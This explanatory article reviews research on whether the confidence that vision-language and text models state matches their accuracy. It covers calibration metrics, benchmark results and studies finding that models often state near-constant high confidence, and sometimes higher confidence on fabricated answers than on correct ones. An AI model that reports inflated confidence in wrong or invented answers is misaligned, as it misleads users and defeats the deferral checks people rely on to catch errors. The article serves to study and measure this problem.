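# Whether the confidence stated by multimodal AI models tracks correctness or fabrication

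## Stated confidence and how it is tested

A vision-language model (VLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Alibaba's Qwen-VL models, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read diagrams and interpret medical scans. Most VLMs have two main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of numerical vectors, and a large language model processes those vectors together with the words of the question and produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the connection between the two parts as a lightweight bridge.

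VLMs' wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. A simple way to look for mistakes is to ask the model how sure it is. Its reply, a number or phrase, is its stated confidence, also called verbalised, verbal or self-reported confidence in research papers. Because anyone can obtain it by typing a question, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, consider it especially important for commercial models that users reach only through text. If stated confidence were reliably lower on wrong answers, a hospital could use it as a deferral gate, accepting answers with confidence above some threshold and sending the rest to a person. Only testing can show whether it is lower on wrong answers, and in particular on answers where the model has invented what it reports.

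### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for a number. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, asked models to follow each answer about a photograph with a confidence rating between 0 and 100%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, instead had models pick from a list of phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases into probabilities in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean or the share of answers with each phrase that had been correct. For multiple-choice questions, Dang and colleagues asked for a separate score for every option. Those scores need not sum to 1, so a model can rate two options as plausible, or all of them as poor.

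Studies also differ in when they ask for the model's confidence. Tian and colleagues compared asking for the answer and probability in one reply with asking for the probability in a second turn. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, also tried pasting the question and answer into a fresh chat and asking how likely the answer was to be correct, by analogy with people, who spot others' errors more easily than their own. Models that write out their reasoning can state their confidence before or after it, and *CALIBER* (2026) points out that this order determines what information the model can use when stating it.

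Different ways of asking a model for its confidence can give results that agree poorly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three formats on five small text-only models from the Qwen2.5 family: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. They set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 for saying that the formats measure the same thing. All three pairs fell short. The number and the labels correlated at 0.126, the labels and the pass decision at 0.247, and the number and the pass decision at −0.069.

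Part of that is because the stated confidence barely varies. Of 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and a nearly constant quantity is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. But the models also chose to pass on 26.8% of the questions where they had written 90 or more. Under that scoring, passing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is below two thirds, so a model that writes 90 and then passes on the same question has given two incompatible estimates. Larger models may be more consistent, but any result from a single prompt depends partly on that prompt.

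### Token probability and agreement

Two other signals often serve as comparisons. At each step of writing, a model computes a probability for every possible next token. Token probability is the probability it gave to the tokens it actually produced. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, averages it over the answer:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

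Here $x$ is the image and question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $T$ is the answer's length. For multiple-choice questions, Dang and colleagues take the probability of each option's label and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1.

Chat interfaces usually hide these probabilities, which also apply to a particular wording rather than to the claim itself. If a claim has twenty natural phrasings, each may get a low probability even though the model would make the claim nearly every time. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave this as a reason for working with stated confidence. A false sentence can also get a high probability because its words follow one another naturally, as in Xiong and colleagues' example of a sentence saying that chocolate milk comes from brown cows.

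The other comparison is agreement across repeated samples. The experimenter asks the same question $M$ times, with some randomness in the model's output, and computes the share of replies $\hat{Y}_i$ that match the original answer $\tilde{Y}$:

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}]$$

If four out of five sampled answers match, the confidence score is 0.8. This method works on closed models, but sampling $M$ answers takes $M$ times as much compute as sampling one, and someone has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same. The score measures stability, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 1.

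Researchers have often treated all these signals as measures of a single quantity. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, a model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to agreement among its sampled answers and to the output of a classifier that reads its internal activations (a pooled correlation of 0.086). The latter two were moderately correlated with each other in most of the conditions tested.

### Confidence in what?

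Models can be wrong in different ways. A model that reports a collapsed lung on a normal chest X-ray has fabricated a finding, since nothing in the image supports it. A model that doesn't mention fluid around the lung that a radiologist can see has omitted a finding. If it puts the fluid on the wrong side, or calls a mild case severe, it has made an ordinary error about something that is really there. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026), a benchmark of chest X-ray reading, sorts these errors, along with faulty inferences and self-contradictions, into eight types and calls them all hallucinations. Many studies use the word this broadly, so a high "hallucination rate" can consist largely of omissions.

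When the answer is a single word or number, the stated confidence can only be the chance that the answer is correct. For example, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI VLM, how many octopuses were in a photograph. It answered one, with 100% confidence, but there were five.

Stated confidence is harder to interpret when a report contains several findings. Wang and Li asked models to describe all findings in an X-ray and added "State your confidence (0–100%)" to the same prompt. A reply of 90% might mean that every finding is right, that a typical finding is right, that the main diagnosis is right, or that nothing is missing. If each of ten findings has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The stated 90% is then accurate for each finding but 55 points too high for the whole report. A researcher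 who marks a report wrong for any error is treating the stated confidence as the chance that the whole report is correct, but the model has no information about that choice unless the prompt specifies it.

It helps to assess confidence in each part of an output separately. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats a response as a sequence of assertions, each hedged to its own degree. A short biography might state a politician's nationality flatly but hedge the birth year. *UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for long answers, includes prompts that ask a model to mark any claim it is unsure of. Xiong and colleagues asked for confidence in each step of a chain of reasoning and multiplied the results, which for ten findings at 90% each would give the 35% above. None of these methods covers omissions, because a model states no confidence in a finding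 it never mentions.

### Calibration and separation

Suppose each answer now has a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 and a mark $z$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy, so that answers at 80% are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $B$ groups of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group by its size $n_b$:

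$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is zero. The formula takes absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro therefore proposed a companion measure, the net calibration error, that keeps the sign. ECE also depends on the grouping. For one signal in Ghosh and colleagues' study, it rose from 0.034 to 0.050 when they switched from ten groups to fifteen.

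AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a measure of separation. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. With ties counting as half a win,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

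An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence gives no information about whether an answer is correct, and 1 means that it perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Only the order of the confidences matters, so adding five points to each of them doesn't change the result. AUROC is undefined when a model makes no errors and unstable when it makes only a few.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $z_i$, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$, and lower is better. It combines calibration and separation. When answers are grouped by identical confidence, the score equals the squared calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Some developers also use the Brier score as a training reward.

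If a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets 90 right, all its answers fall into one group whose accuracy equals its confidence, so ECE is 0. AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer ties with every wrong one. If the same model gets only 40 right on 100 harder questions and still states 90% each time, AUROC stays at 0.5 but ECE rises to 0.5, even though the model's way of stating confidence has not changed.

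The reverse case is a model that gets half its answers right, with a stated confidence of 70% on every right answer and 60% on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1. Grouping the two confidence values separately gives an ECE of 0.45, because the right answers are 30 points underconfident and the wrong ones 60 points overconfident. Grouping them together would give 0.15. A model that was also half right on these questions, but had a stated confidence of 50% on every answer, would have an ECE of 0.

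| Case | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 right, all at 90% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 40 of 100 right, all at 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 50 of 100 right; right at 70%, wrong at 60% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.225 |
| 50 of 100 right, all at 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model in the third row is ideal for a deferral gate, since a threshold of 65% accepts every right answer and stops every wrong one. The other three are useless for this purpose because any threshold accepts all of their answers or none. ECE ranks the ideal model near the bottom. The Brier score ranks the models correctly within the set where half the answers are right, but only by a small margin, and across sets it mostly reflects accuracy.

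Xiong and colleagues report a real case close to the first row. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step through school arithmetic problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE of 0.064 looks excellent, but its confidence never varied, so it could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version on 842 questions where they could compare signals directly. Stated confidence had about half the ECE of sample agreement (0.033 against 0.068) but also half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). After calibration, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy, like a forecaster who predicts the historical average every day.

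Researchers disagree about which measure to prioritize. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) rates AUROC as less useful for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for stated confidence because models often put their numbers on the wrong scale but may still keep them in the right order. The scale matters a great deal if a person will read "90%" and act on it, but the case for AUROC is stronger for a gate that accepts answers above a confidence threshold. A few hundred answers of known correctness can show that a model's "95%" means 60%, so a wrong scale can be corrected, at least while new cases resemble the old ones. If right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence, however, no rescaling can separate them. A safety signal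 must first separate right answers from wrong ones, and a low ECE is not evidence that it does. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a working gate uses one, so some studies also report coverage (the share of cases the gate accepts) and selective risk (the error rate among them).

### Early studies, 2022 to 2024

Work on stated confidence began with text-only models that are now several generations old. In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. They believed this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. Their training labels were the model's measured accuracy on each type of question, so an easy question of a hard type still got a low label. After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score of 0.220 on questions with several valid answers,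 against 0.341 for a fixed guess that gave every answer the same confidence (lower is better). On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the fixed guess at 0.153, while token probability scored 0.104.

That same year, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported more encouraging results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, but they measured confidence differently. They showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the token probability of "true". Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was far more likely to be right on answers that scored above 50% than on its answers overall. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. In early experiments the model wrote this prediction as a percentage, but they saw no major gain from this and used a separate numerical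 output instead. The paper's title is therefore weak support for trusting a number that a model writes in a chat.

Kadavath and colleagues noted in passing that token probabilities looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards replies people prefer. In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared such probabilities with stated confidence in ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama 2 chat model, and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated. On trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for its answer probabilities. Token probabilities were not available for most of these models, so the team estimated them from how often each answer came up in ten samples. The comparison is therefore close to one between stated confidence and sample agreement. The advantage of stated confidence was mainly in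 calibration. On a measure of how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped, GPT-4's stated confidence on trivia scored 0.937, slightly below the 0.950 for the sampled probabilities.

At about the same time, Xiong and colleagues directly tested how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and their results were less favorable. Across eight sets of questions, stated confidence fell mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, which they suggest may be an imitation of how people talk about confidence. GPT-4's average AUROC was 0.627 and GPT-3's was 0.513. For GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic, agreement across five samples raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. The two papers' findings are compatible, although one recommends stated confidence and the other doubts it, because a signal can be better calibrated than its rival and still be poor at picking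 out errors. More recent models also state mostly high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three recent open models gave less than 50% confidence on fewer than one reply in twenty, and that high values dominated among wrong answers too.

In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro applied the method to images. They asked GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 39 questions about their own photographs of Japan, each of which required the model to count objects or identify the place shown. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time with a mean confidence of 62.6%, and Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time with a mean confidence of 88.4%. On a photograph of a large flock of birds, GPT-4V declined to count and stated 0% confidence, while Gemini Pro Vision answered 100 birds with 80% confidence.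 With 39 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about eight points, so Gemini Pro Vision's overconfidence is clear, but GPT-4V's could be partly due to chance. The study reported calibration error but not AUROC, and its averages don't show whether either model stated lower confidence for its wrong answers.

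## General questions about images, video and mathematics

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro used only 39 photographs, enough to detect gross overconfidence but little else. In 2025, Xuan and colleagues ran a much larger test on more than a dozen VLMs in three groups. Instruction-tuned models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, are trained mainly to follow requests. Text reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and the open model Skywork-R1V2, write out their reasoning in words before they answer. The third group, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can also work with the image itself while they reason. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

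The questions came from five public benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has exam-style questions about images from many disciplines, here with ten options each. VideoMMMU has questions about instructional videos, and each model saw 32 evenly spaced frames per video. Visual SimpleQA has factual questions that depend on a picture, and MathVista and MathVision have maths problems with diagrams. The models were told to reason step by step, then give an answer, then state a confidence from 0% to 100%. Most prompts included a sample reply with 80% confidence, which might have drawn the models towards that number, but most models gave confidences well above it.

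### Confidence that ignores difficulty

The main results are accuracy and ECE, computed over ten groups of answers. An appendix adds AUROC. The table shows seven of the models on two of the benchmarks (7B and 72B mean 7 billion and 72 billion parameters).

| Model | MMMU-Pro: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | MathVision: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.800 | 56.0% | 0.111 | 0.822 |
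| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.790 | 52.4% | 0.327 | 0.724 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.700 | 51.0% | 0.447 | 0.676 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 55.2% | 0.312 | 0.705 | 39.6% | 0.427 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.689 | 43.0% | 0.535 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.658 | 40.8% | 0.580 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 38.7% | 0.496 | 0.593 | 24.9% | 0.660 | 0.547 |

Adding a model's accuracy to its ECE gives a fair estimate of its mean confidence here, because most of these models were overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy, and it equals that gap when a model is overconfident in every group. For GPT-4.1 the sum is about 97% on both MMMU-Pro and MathVision, although the model got 65% of the first right and 43% of the second. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B the sum is 88% on MMMU-Pro and 91% on MathVision,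 although its accuracy was much lower on MathVision.

The pattern was the same for video questions. GPT-4.1 got 74.9% right when it had to pick out information from a video, but 40.8% when it had to apply the video's lesson to a new problem. Its ECE rose from 0.225 to 0.549, about as much as its accuracy fell. When Xuan and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was 8.4 points lower with ten answer options than with four. Its confidence was no lower, so its ECE was 9.0 points higher.

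o3 behaved differently. On the same two kinds of video question its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 41.7%, but its ECE only went from 0.073 to 0.092. Since mean confidence has to lie within the ECE of accuracy, o3's mean confidence must have dropped by at least 16 points. So at least one VLM in 2025 did state lower confidence on harder material.

A gate must also pick out the wrong answers within one kind of question. o3's AUROC of 0.800 on MMMU-Pro is high enough to help send doubtful cases to a person, though many errors would still get through. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an AUROC of 0.510 on MathVision, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for this purpose.

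ECE and AUROC sometimes rank the models differently. On MathVision, Skywork-R1V2 had a worse ECE than o4-mini but a slightly better AUROC. On Visual SimpleQA, Qwen2.5-VL had an AUROC of 0.785 at 7B and 0.564 at 72B, even though the larger model answered far more questions correctly. Within a model family, the confidence of a more capable model therefore does not necessarily separate correct answers from incorrect ones any better.

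MathVista is an outlier. All fourteen models in the appendix had AUROCs between 0.564 and 0.648 on it, and o3 (0.586) came below GPT-4.1 (0.632). Their accuracies were also unusually close, from 40% to 50%, while the same models ranged from 18% to 56% on MathVision. One possible explanation is that the scoring program rejected many right answers because of their format. That would pull the accuracy of strong models down towards that of weak ones and make well-founded confidence look misplaced. Until someone checks this, the MathVista results are weak evidence about any of these models.

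### The same problem as image and as text

A model can get a visual question wrong because it misreads the image or because it reasons badly about it. The benchmark IsoBench helps to separate these two causes by posing each problem in a visual and a textual version. A function appears as a plot or a formula, a chess position as a picture of the board or the list of moves that led to it, a network as a drawing or a table of its connections, and a science question with a diagram or a description. Xuan and colleagues asked models for their confidence on both versions. The table gives the image result first and the text result second.

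| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.5% / 89.7% | 0.037 / 0.081 | 0.751 / 0.933 |
| o4-mini | 78.1% / 88.8% | 0.110 / 0.058 | 0.737 / 0.840 |
| o1 | 69.0% / 87.2% | 0.265 / 0.109 | 0.669 / 0.884 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% / 85.9% | 0.216 / 0.131 | 0.569 / 0.773 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.7% / 78.2% | 0.431 / 0.200 | 0.550 / 0.734 |

Qwen2.5-VL 72B's ECE more than doubled when problems came as images instead of text, because its accuracy was 24.5 points lower and its confidence hardly changed (about 97% on images and 98% on text, calculated as before). The clearest case is the function problems, where the model got 99.1% right when given formulas but 60.3% when given plots. It could therefore do the mathematics, and most of its errors on plots must come from misreading the curve. Its mean confidence on plots was still about 96%, and its AUROC of 0.461 was slightly worse than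 chance.

Misreading a curve is a perceptual error rather than a fabrication, and no model's stated confidence reliably indicated when it had happened. With the standard prompt, GPT-4.1 had the highest AUROC on the plots, at 0.610, and o3 had 0.551.

o3 seems to reverse the usual pattern, with a lower ECE on images than on text. That is mostly because it was underconfident on easy text problems. It got 99.3% of the formula problems right with an ECE of 0.075, and with so few errors there was almost no room for overconfidence. By AUROC, o3 was better on text, like nearly every other model in the study.

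Part of the gap in AUROC between images and text comes from how the difficulty of the subjects varies in each format, because the pooled figures mix easy and hard subjects. On text, GPT-4.1 got 99.2% of the mathematics right but 51.0% of the chess. A model that is less confident about chess than about algebra will have a good pooled AUROC even if it can't tell its good chess answers from its bad ones. Within chess alone, GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.694 on images and 0.745 on text, a much smaller difference than between the pooled figures of 0.569 and 0.773.

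One version of MMMU-Pro puts the question, the options and the figure together in a picture, and the prompt tells the model to write out the question and then solve it. Accuracy fell and ECE rose for every model on this version. For InternVL3 78B, an open instruction-tuned model, accuracy dropped from 55.1% to 44.5%, and ECE again rose by about as much, from 0.387 to 0.496. But most models' confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones about as well as before, with AUROC going from 0.689 to 0.691 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.800 to 0.803 for o3.

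### Does reasoning with images help?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that reasoning with images improves calibration and that reasoning in text also helps a little. The evidence that text reasoning helps is thin. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version of Kimi-VL, an open model, had an accuracy 6.5 points higher than the instruction-tuned version and an ECE 5.9 points lower, so its confidence was about the same but it was right more often. On the video questions about picking out information, the reasoning version was less accurate and had a higher ECE (0.343 against 0.203). The comparison between GPT-4.1 and o1 looks similar, with o1's accuracy on MathVision 8.0 points higher and its ECE 8.8 points lower.

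o3 was clearly better calibrated than o1 on MMMU-Pro. Its ECE was 0.047 against o1's 0.245, although it was only 3.3 points more accurate, and its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. It is much less clear whether image reasoning caused this. The group with image reasoning contains two models from one company, and their calibration differs a lot. On MathVision, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.327, about three times o3's, at similar accuracy.

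Results on IsoBench also cast doubt on whether reasoning with images explains o3's better calibration. On chess problems shown as pictures, o3's ECE was 0.162 and o1's was 0.522. On the same problems given as lists of moves, the figures were 0.106 and 0.425. Most of o3's advantage remained without images, so something else in its training may have made it state confidence more carefully in general. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has not published enough about the two models to explain their results. A better test would compare one model with its image reasoning switched on and off.

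### Asking about the image first

The same study proposes a prompting method meant to make a model take account of how well it has seen the image. It has two steps:

1. The model describes the image in detail and states its confidence in the description. It does not solve the problem yet.
2. A second prompt contains the image, the description and the confidence from the first step. It asks the model to solve the problem, to take its earlier confidence into account, and to state a confidence in the final answer.

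Xuan and colleagues tested this on the image half of IsoBench with the two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. For the 72B model, ECE fell from 0.431 to 0.365 and accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.0%. For the 7B model, ECE fell from 0.467 to 0.424 and accuracy rose from 47.7% to 49.2%. The comparison methods did worse overall. With the 72B model, asking for three guesses and a probability for each gave an ECE of 0.447, and asking for the confidence in a second turn, after the answer, gave 0.402. Asking in a second turn still beat the new method on chess and, for the 7B model, on network problems.

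These gains are small next to the problem. Half of the 72B model's improvement in ECE comes from getting more answers right, and its mean confidence fell only from about 97% to about 93%, while its accuracy was 57%. The same model that misreads the plots also writes the description in the first step, and if it is as sure of a bad description as of a good one, the second step has no basis for correcting its confidence. The study reports no AUROC for this method, so there is no evidence that it helps stated confidence distinguish correct answers from errors. Asking in a second turn did improve AUROC for the OpenAI reasoning models. On images, it rose from 0.669 to 0.740 for o1 and from 0.737 to 0.781 for o4-mini.

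### Newer models on Humanity's Last Exam

Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* gives calibration figures for newer models, based on their stated confidence. The exam has 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects, written by specialists for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Only 14% of the questions require an image, and the published figures combine these with the text questions. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error in percentage points. This measure squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers before averaging, so large gaps count for more, and it is never smaller than expected calibration error (ECE) for the same groups.

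When the exam first came out, models typically got less than 10% right, with calibration errors above 80. In August 2025, the top entry on an earlier copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50. By November 2026, the top entry had 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39. If confidence had stayed the same, the 29.5-point gain in accuracy would by itself have cut the error by roughly that much. The error fell by only 11 points, which suggests that the newer leader is also more confident.

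Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* names some of the entries as they stood in May 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2% | 47 |

A later entry on the Scale Labs board has a calibration error of 20 and an accuracy of 46.5%, almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The two models' calibration errors differ by tens of points, so accuracy does not determine how overconfident a model is.

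The exam probably makes models look worse than they would on everyday questions. Its makers admitted a question only if several leading models of the time had failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, had done no better than guessing. This selects for questions that models got wrong, including those they got wrong confidently, and later models may share some of the same weaknesses. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a preregistered study of older OpenAI models in which overconfidence grew with difficulty, as it often does in people.

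Some of the official answers are also wrong. According to Wikipedia, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the exam's makers partly replicated this finding. Those two subjects make up 18% of the exam, so errors there would affect about one question in twenty, far too few to account for calibration errors of 40 or 50.

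The pooled number is a poor measure of VLMs' overconfidence on image questions. If a model were 40 points more overconfident on those questions than on the others, its average overconfidence over the whole exam would rise by less than six points. The board also has no measure of separation, meaning how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, although CAIS already uses miscalibration on this exam as one of six tests in the Risk Index, a safety ranking described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Humanity's Sixth Sense consists entirely of image and video questions, but Scale Labs ranks models on it by accuracy alone. In October 2026 it listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 53.6%.

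## Invented facts in text-only models

When a model describes a syndrome that someone made up for a test, every detail in its answer is a fabrication, whereas a VLM that misreads a curve is wrong about something that exists. Text-only models are convenient for studying fabrication because they have only the question and their training to go on. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason, 2026) reports that four families of small open models stated higher confidence on fabrications than on correct answers. A deferral gate based on that stated confidence would do worse than picking cases at random, because it would accept fabrications before correct answers.

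### Mason's experiment

Mason used five types of question and describes the confidence on most of them only in words.

| Type of question | Example | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | The capital of France | Moderate |
| True but implausible facts | Wombat droppings are cube-shaped | Moderate |
| Plausible inventions | A syndrome with a made-up name | Highest |
| Obvious inventions | A treaty that never existed | Not reported |
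| Private or future matters | Will it rain next Thursday? | Lower |

The models came from the OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and the confidence question was "How confident are you in this answer?" AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. An AUROC of 0.3 means that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 30% of the time, so wrong answers tend to have higher stated confidence.

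The paper doesn't give the confidence scale, the number of questions behind these figures or the result for each model. It gives much more detail about a companion experiment on other signals, in which Mason put 200 questions to one model from each family, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and collected 800 replies. Half of the questions had answers, of which 80 were ordinary facts and 20 were strange but true. The unanswerable half had 25 questions each about fictional people or papers, fictional historical events, fabricated citations, and future, private or impossible matters.

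A reply counted as correct if it gave the right answer or declined an unanswerable question. A reply that hedged and then invented something counted as wrong. Mason first labelled replies by matching text, but only 68.8% of those labels were right. In the final method, a program checked clear-cut facts and Qwen3, one of the four models under test, judged everything else. Mason reviewed 80 labels by hand and agreed with 75.

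### How the choice of questions affects the result

Suppose a model states 70% confidence on facts it knows, 90% on plausible inventions and 40% on questions about the future, where it guesses wrong. A right answer then gets higher confidence than a wrong one only if the wrong one is about the future, so AUROC equals the share of wrong answers that are about the future. If that share is 30%, AUROC is 0.3, and if it is 70%, AUROC is 0.7, even though the model is the same. In the 200-question set, three quarters of the unanswerable questions were about invented things, and a similar mix in the confidence test would have put AUROC well below 0.5.

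The companion experiment counted declining an unanswerable question as correct. The four models' accuracy there was 75.8%, so even if they got every answerable question right, they must have declined more than half of the unanswerable ones. A model that declines to predict next Thursday's weather and then states 10% confidence in its "answer" has behaved sensibly, but under these labels it counts as correct with low confidence, which lowers AUROC. If Mason used the same labels for the confidence test, some of the inversion could also come from models declining and then reporting low confidence.

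Neither point explains why plausible inventions got higher confidence than the capital of France. This worrying result is hard to reconcile with other data on the same models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 questions from TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions that all have answers. Two of the models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are also in Mason's companion experiment. On average, 91.7% of a model's numeric confidence ratings were 95% or higher, far above the moderate confidence on facts that Mason describes. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, with Llama-3.1 8B highest, so higher confidence weakly predicted correct answers rather than wrong ones.

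Confidence this close to constant also limits how low AUROC can go. If nine in ten right answers and nine in ten wrong answers have the same top confidence value, ties alone keep AUROC above 0.40. Stated confidence must have varied much more in Mason's models than in Cacioli's, perhaps because the prompt was different.

### Could a gate use the signal in reverse?

If stated confidence is reliably higher on wrong answers, a gate could accept the low-confidence answers and send the others to a person. Reversing a signal turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so Mason's range would become 0.64 to 0.72. In the companion experiment, response length had an AUROC of 0.63, no single feature of the text exceeded 0.70, and a measure of the model's internal uncertainty reached 0.757. Reversed confidence might therefore be one of the best text signals available, though Mason does not report trying it. It would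 also conflict with the paper's main thesis that text cannot carry the information a supervisor needs, because confidence that is reliably higher on wrong answers would help a supervisor find them.

A single rule would work only if the relationship between stated confidence and correctness kept the same direction, and it probably doesn't. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence of Llama-3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.564 on TriviaQA and 0.161 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA figure is shaky because the model made very few errors there by that study's scoring, but the two results don't support a single rule for this model.

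Whether confidence rises or falls with correctness also varies between models on the same task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models judge the age of an answer's author. Confidence correlated negatively with correctness for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, and weakly positively (0.119) for Claude Fable 5. A hospital or company could use labelled cases to learn the direction for its own model. But in the example with inventions and the future, a gate set to accept low-confidence answers because that suited the first mix of questions would accept mostly wrong answers after a change to the second.

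### A study that exists in only one world

Mason also argues that the problem is one of principle, and gives two theorems with computer-checked proofs. The first concerns a model that sees only the question. Let $\pi(r \mid q)$ be the probability that it gives response $r$ to question $q$. Mason calls the model honest in a given world, with margin $\epsilon$, if it meets two conditions:

- When the question has an answer in that world, the model gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.
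- When the question has no answer there, the model declines with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.

Now ask what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, so honesty requires reporting its conclusion. In world B there is no such researcher and honesty requires declining. The model receives the same words in both worlds, so its probabilities are the same in both. To be honest in both it would need

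$$\pi(\text{correct answer} \mid q) + \pi(\text{decline} \mid q) \ge 2(1-\epsilon),$$

which is more than 1 whenever $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. With a margin of 0.1, the two probabilities would have to add up to at least 180%.

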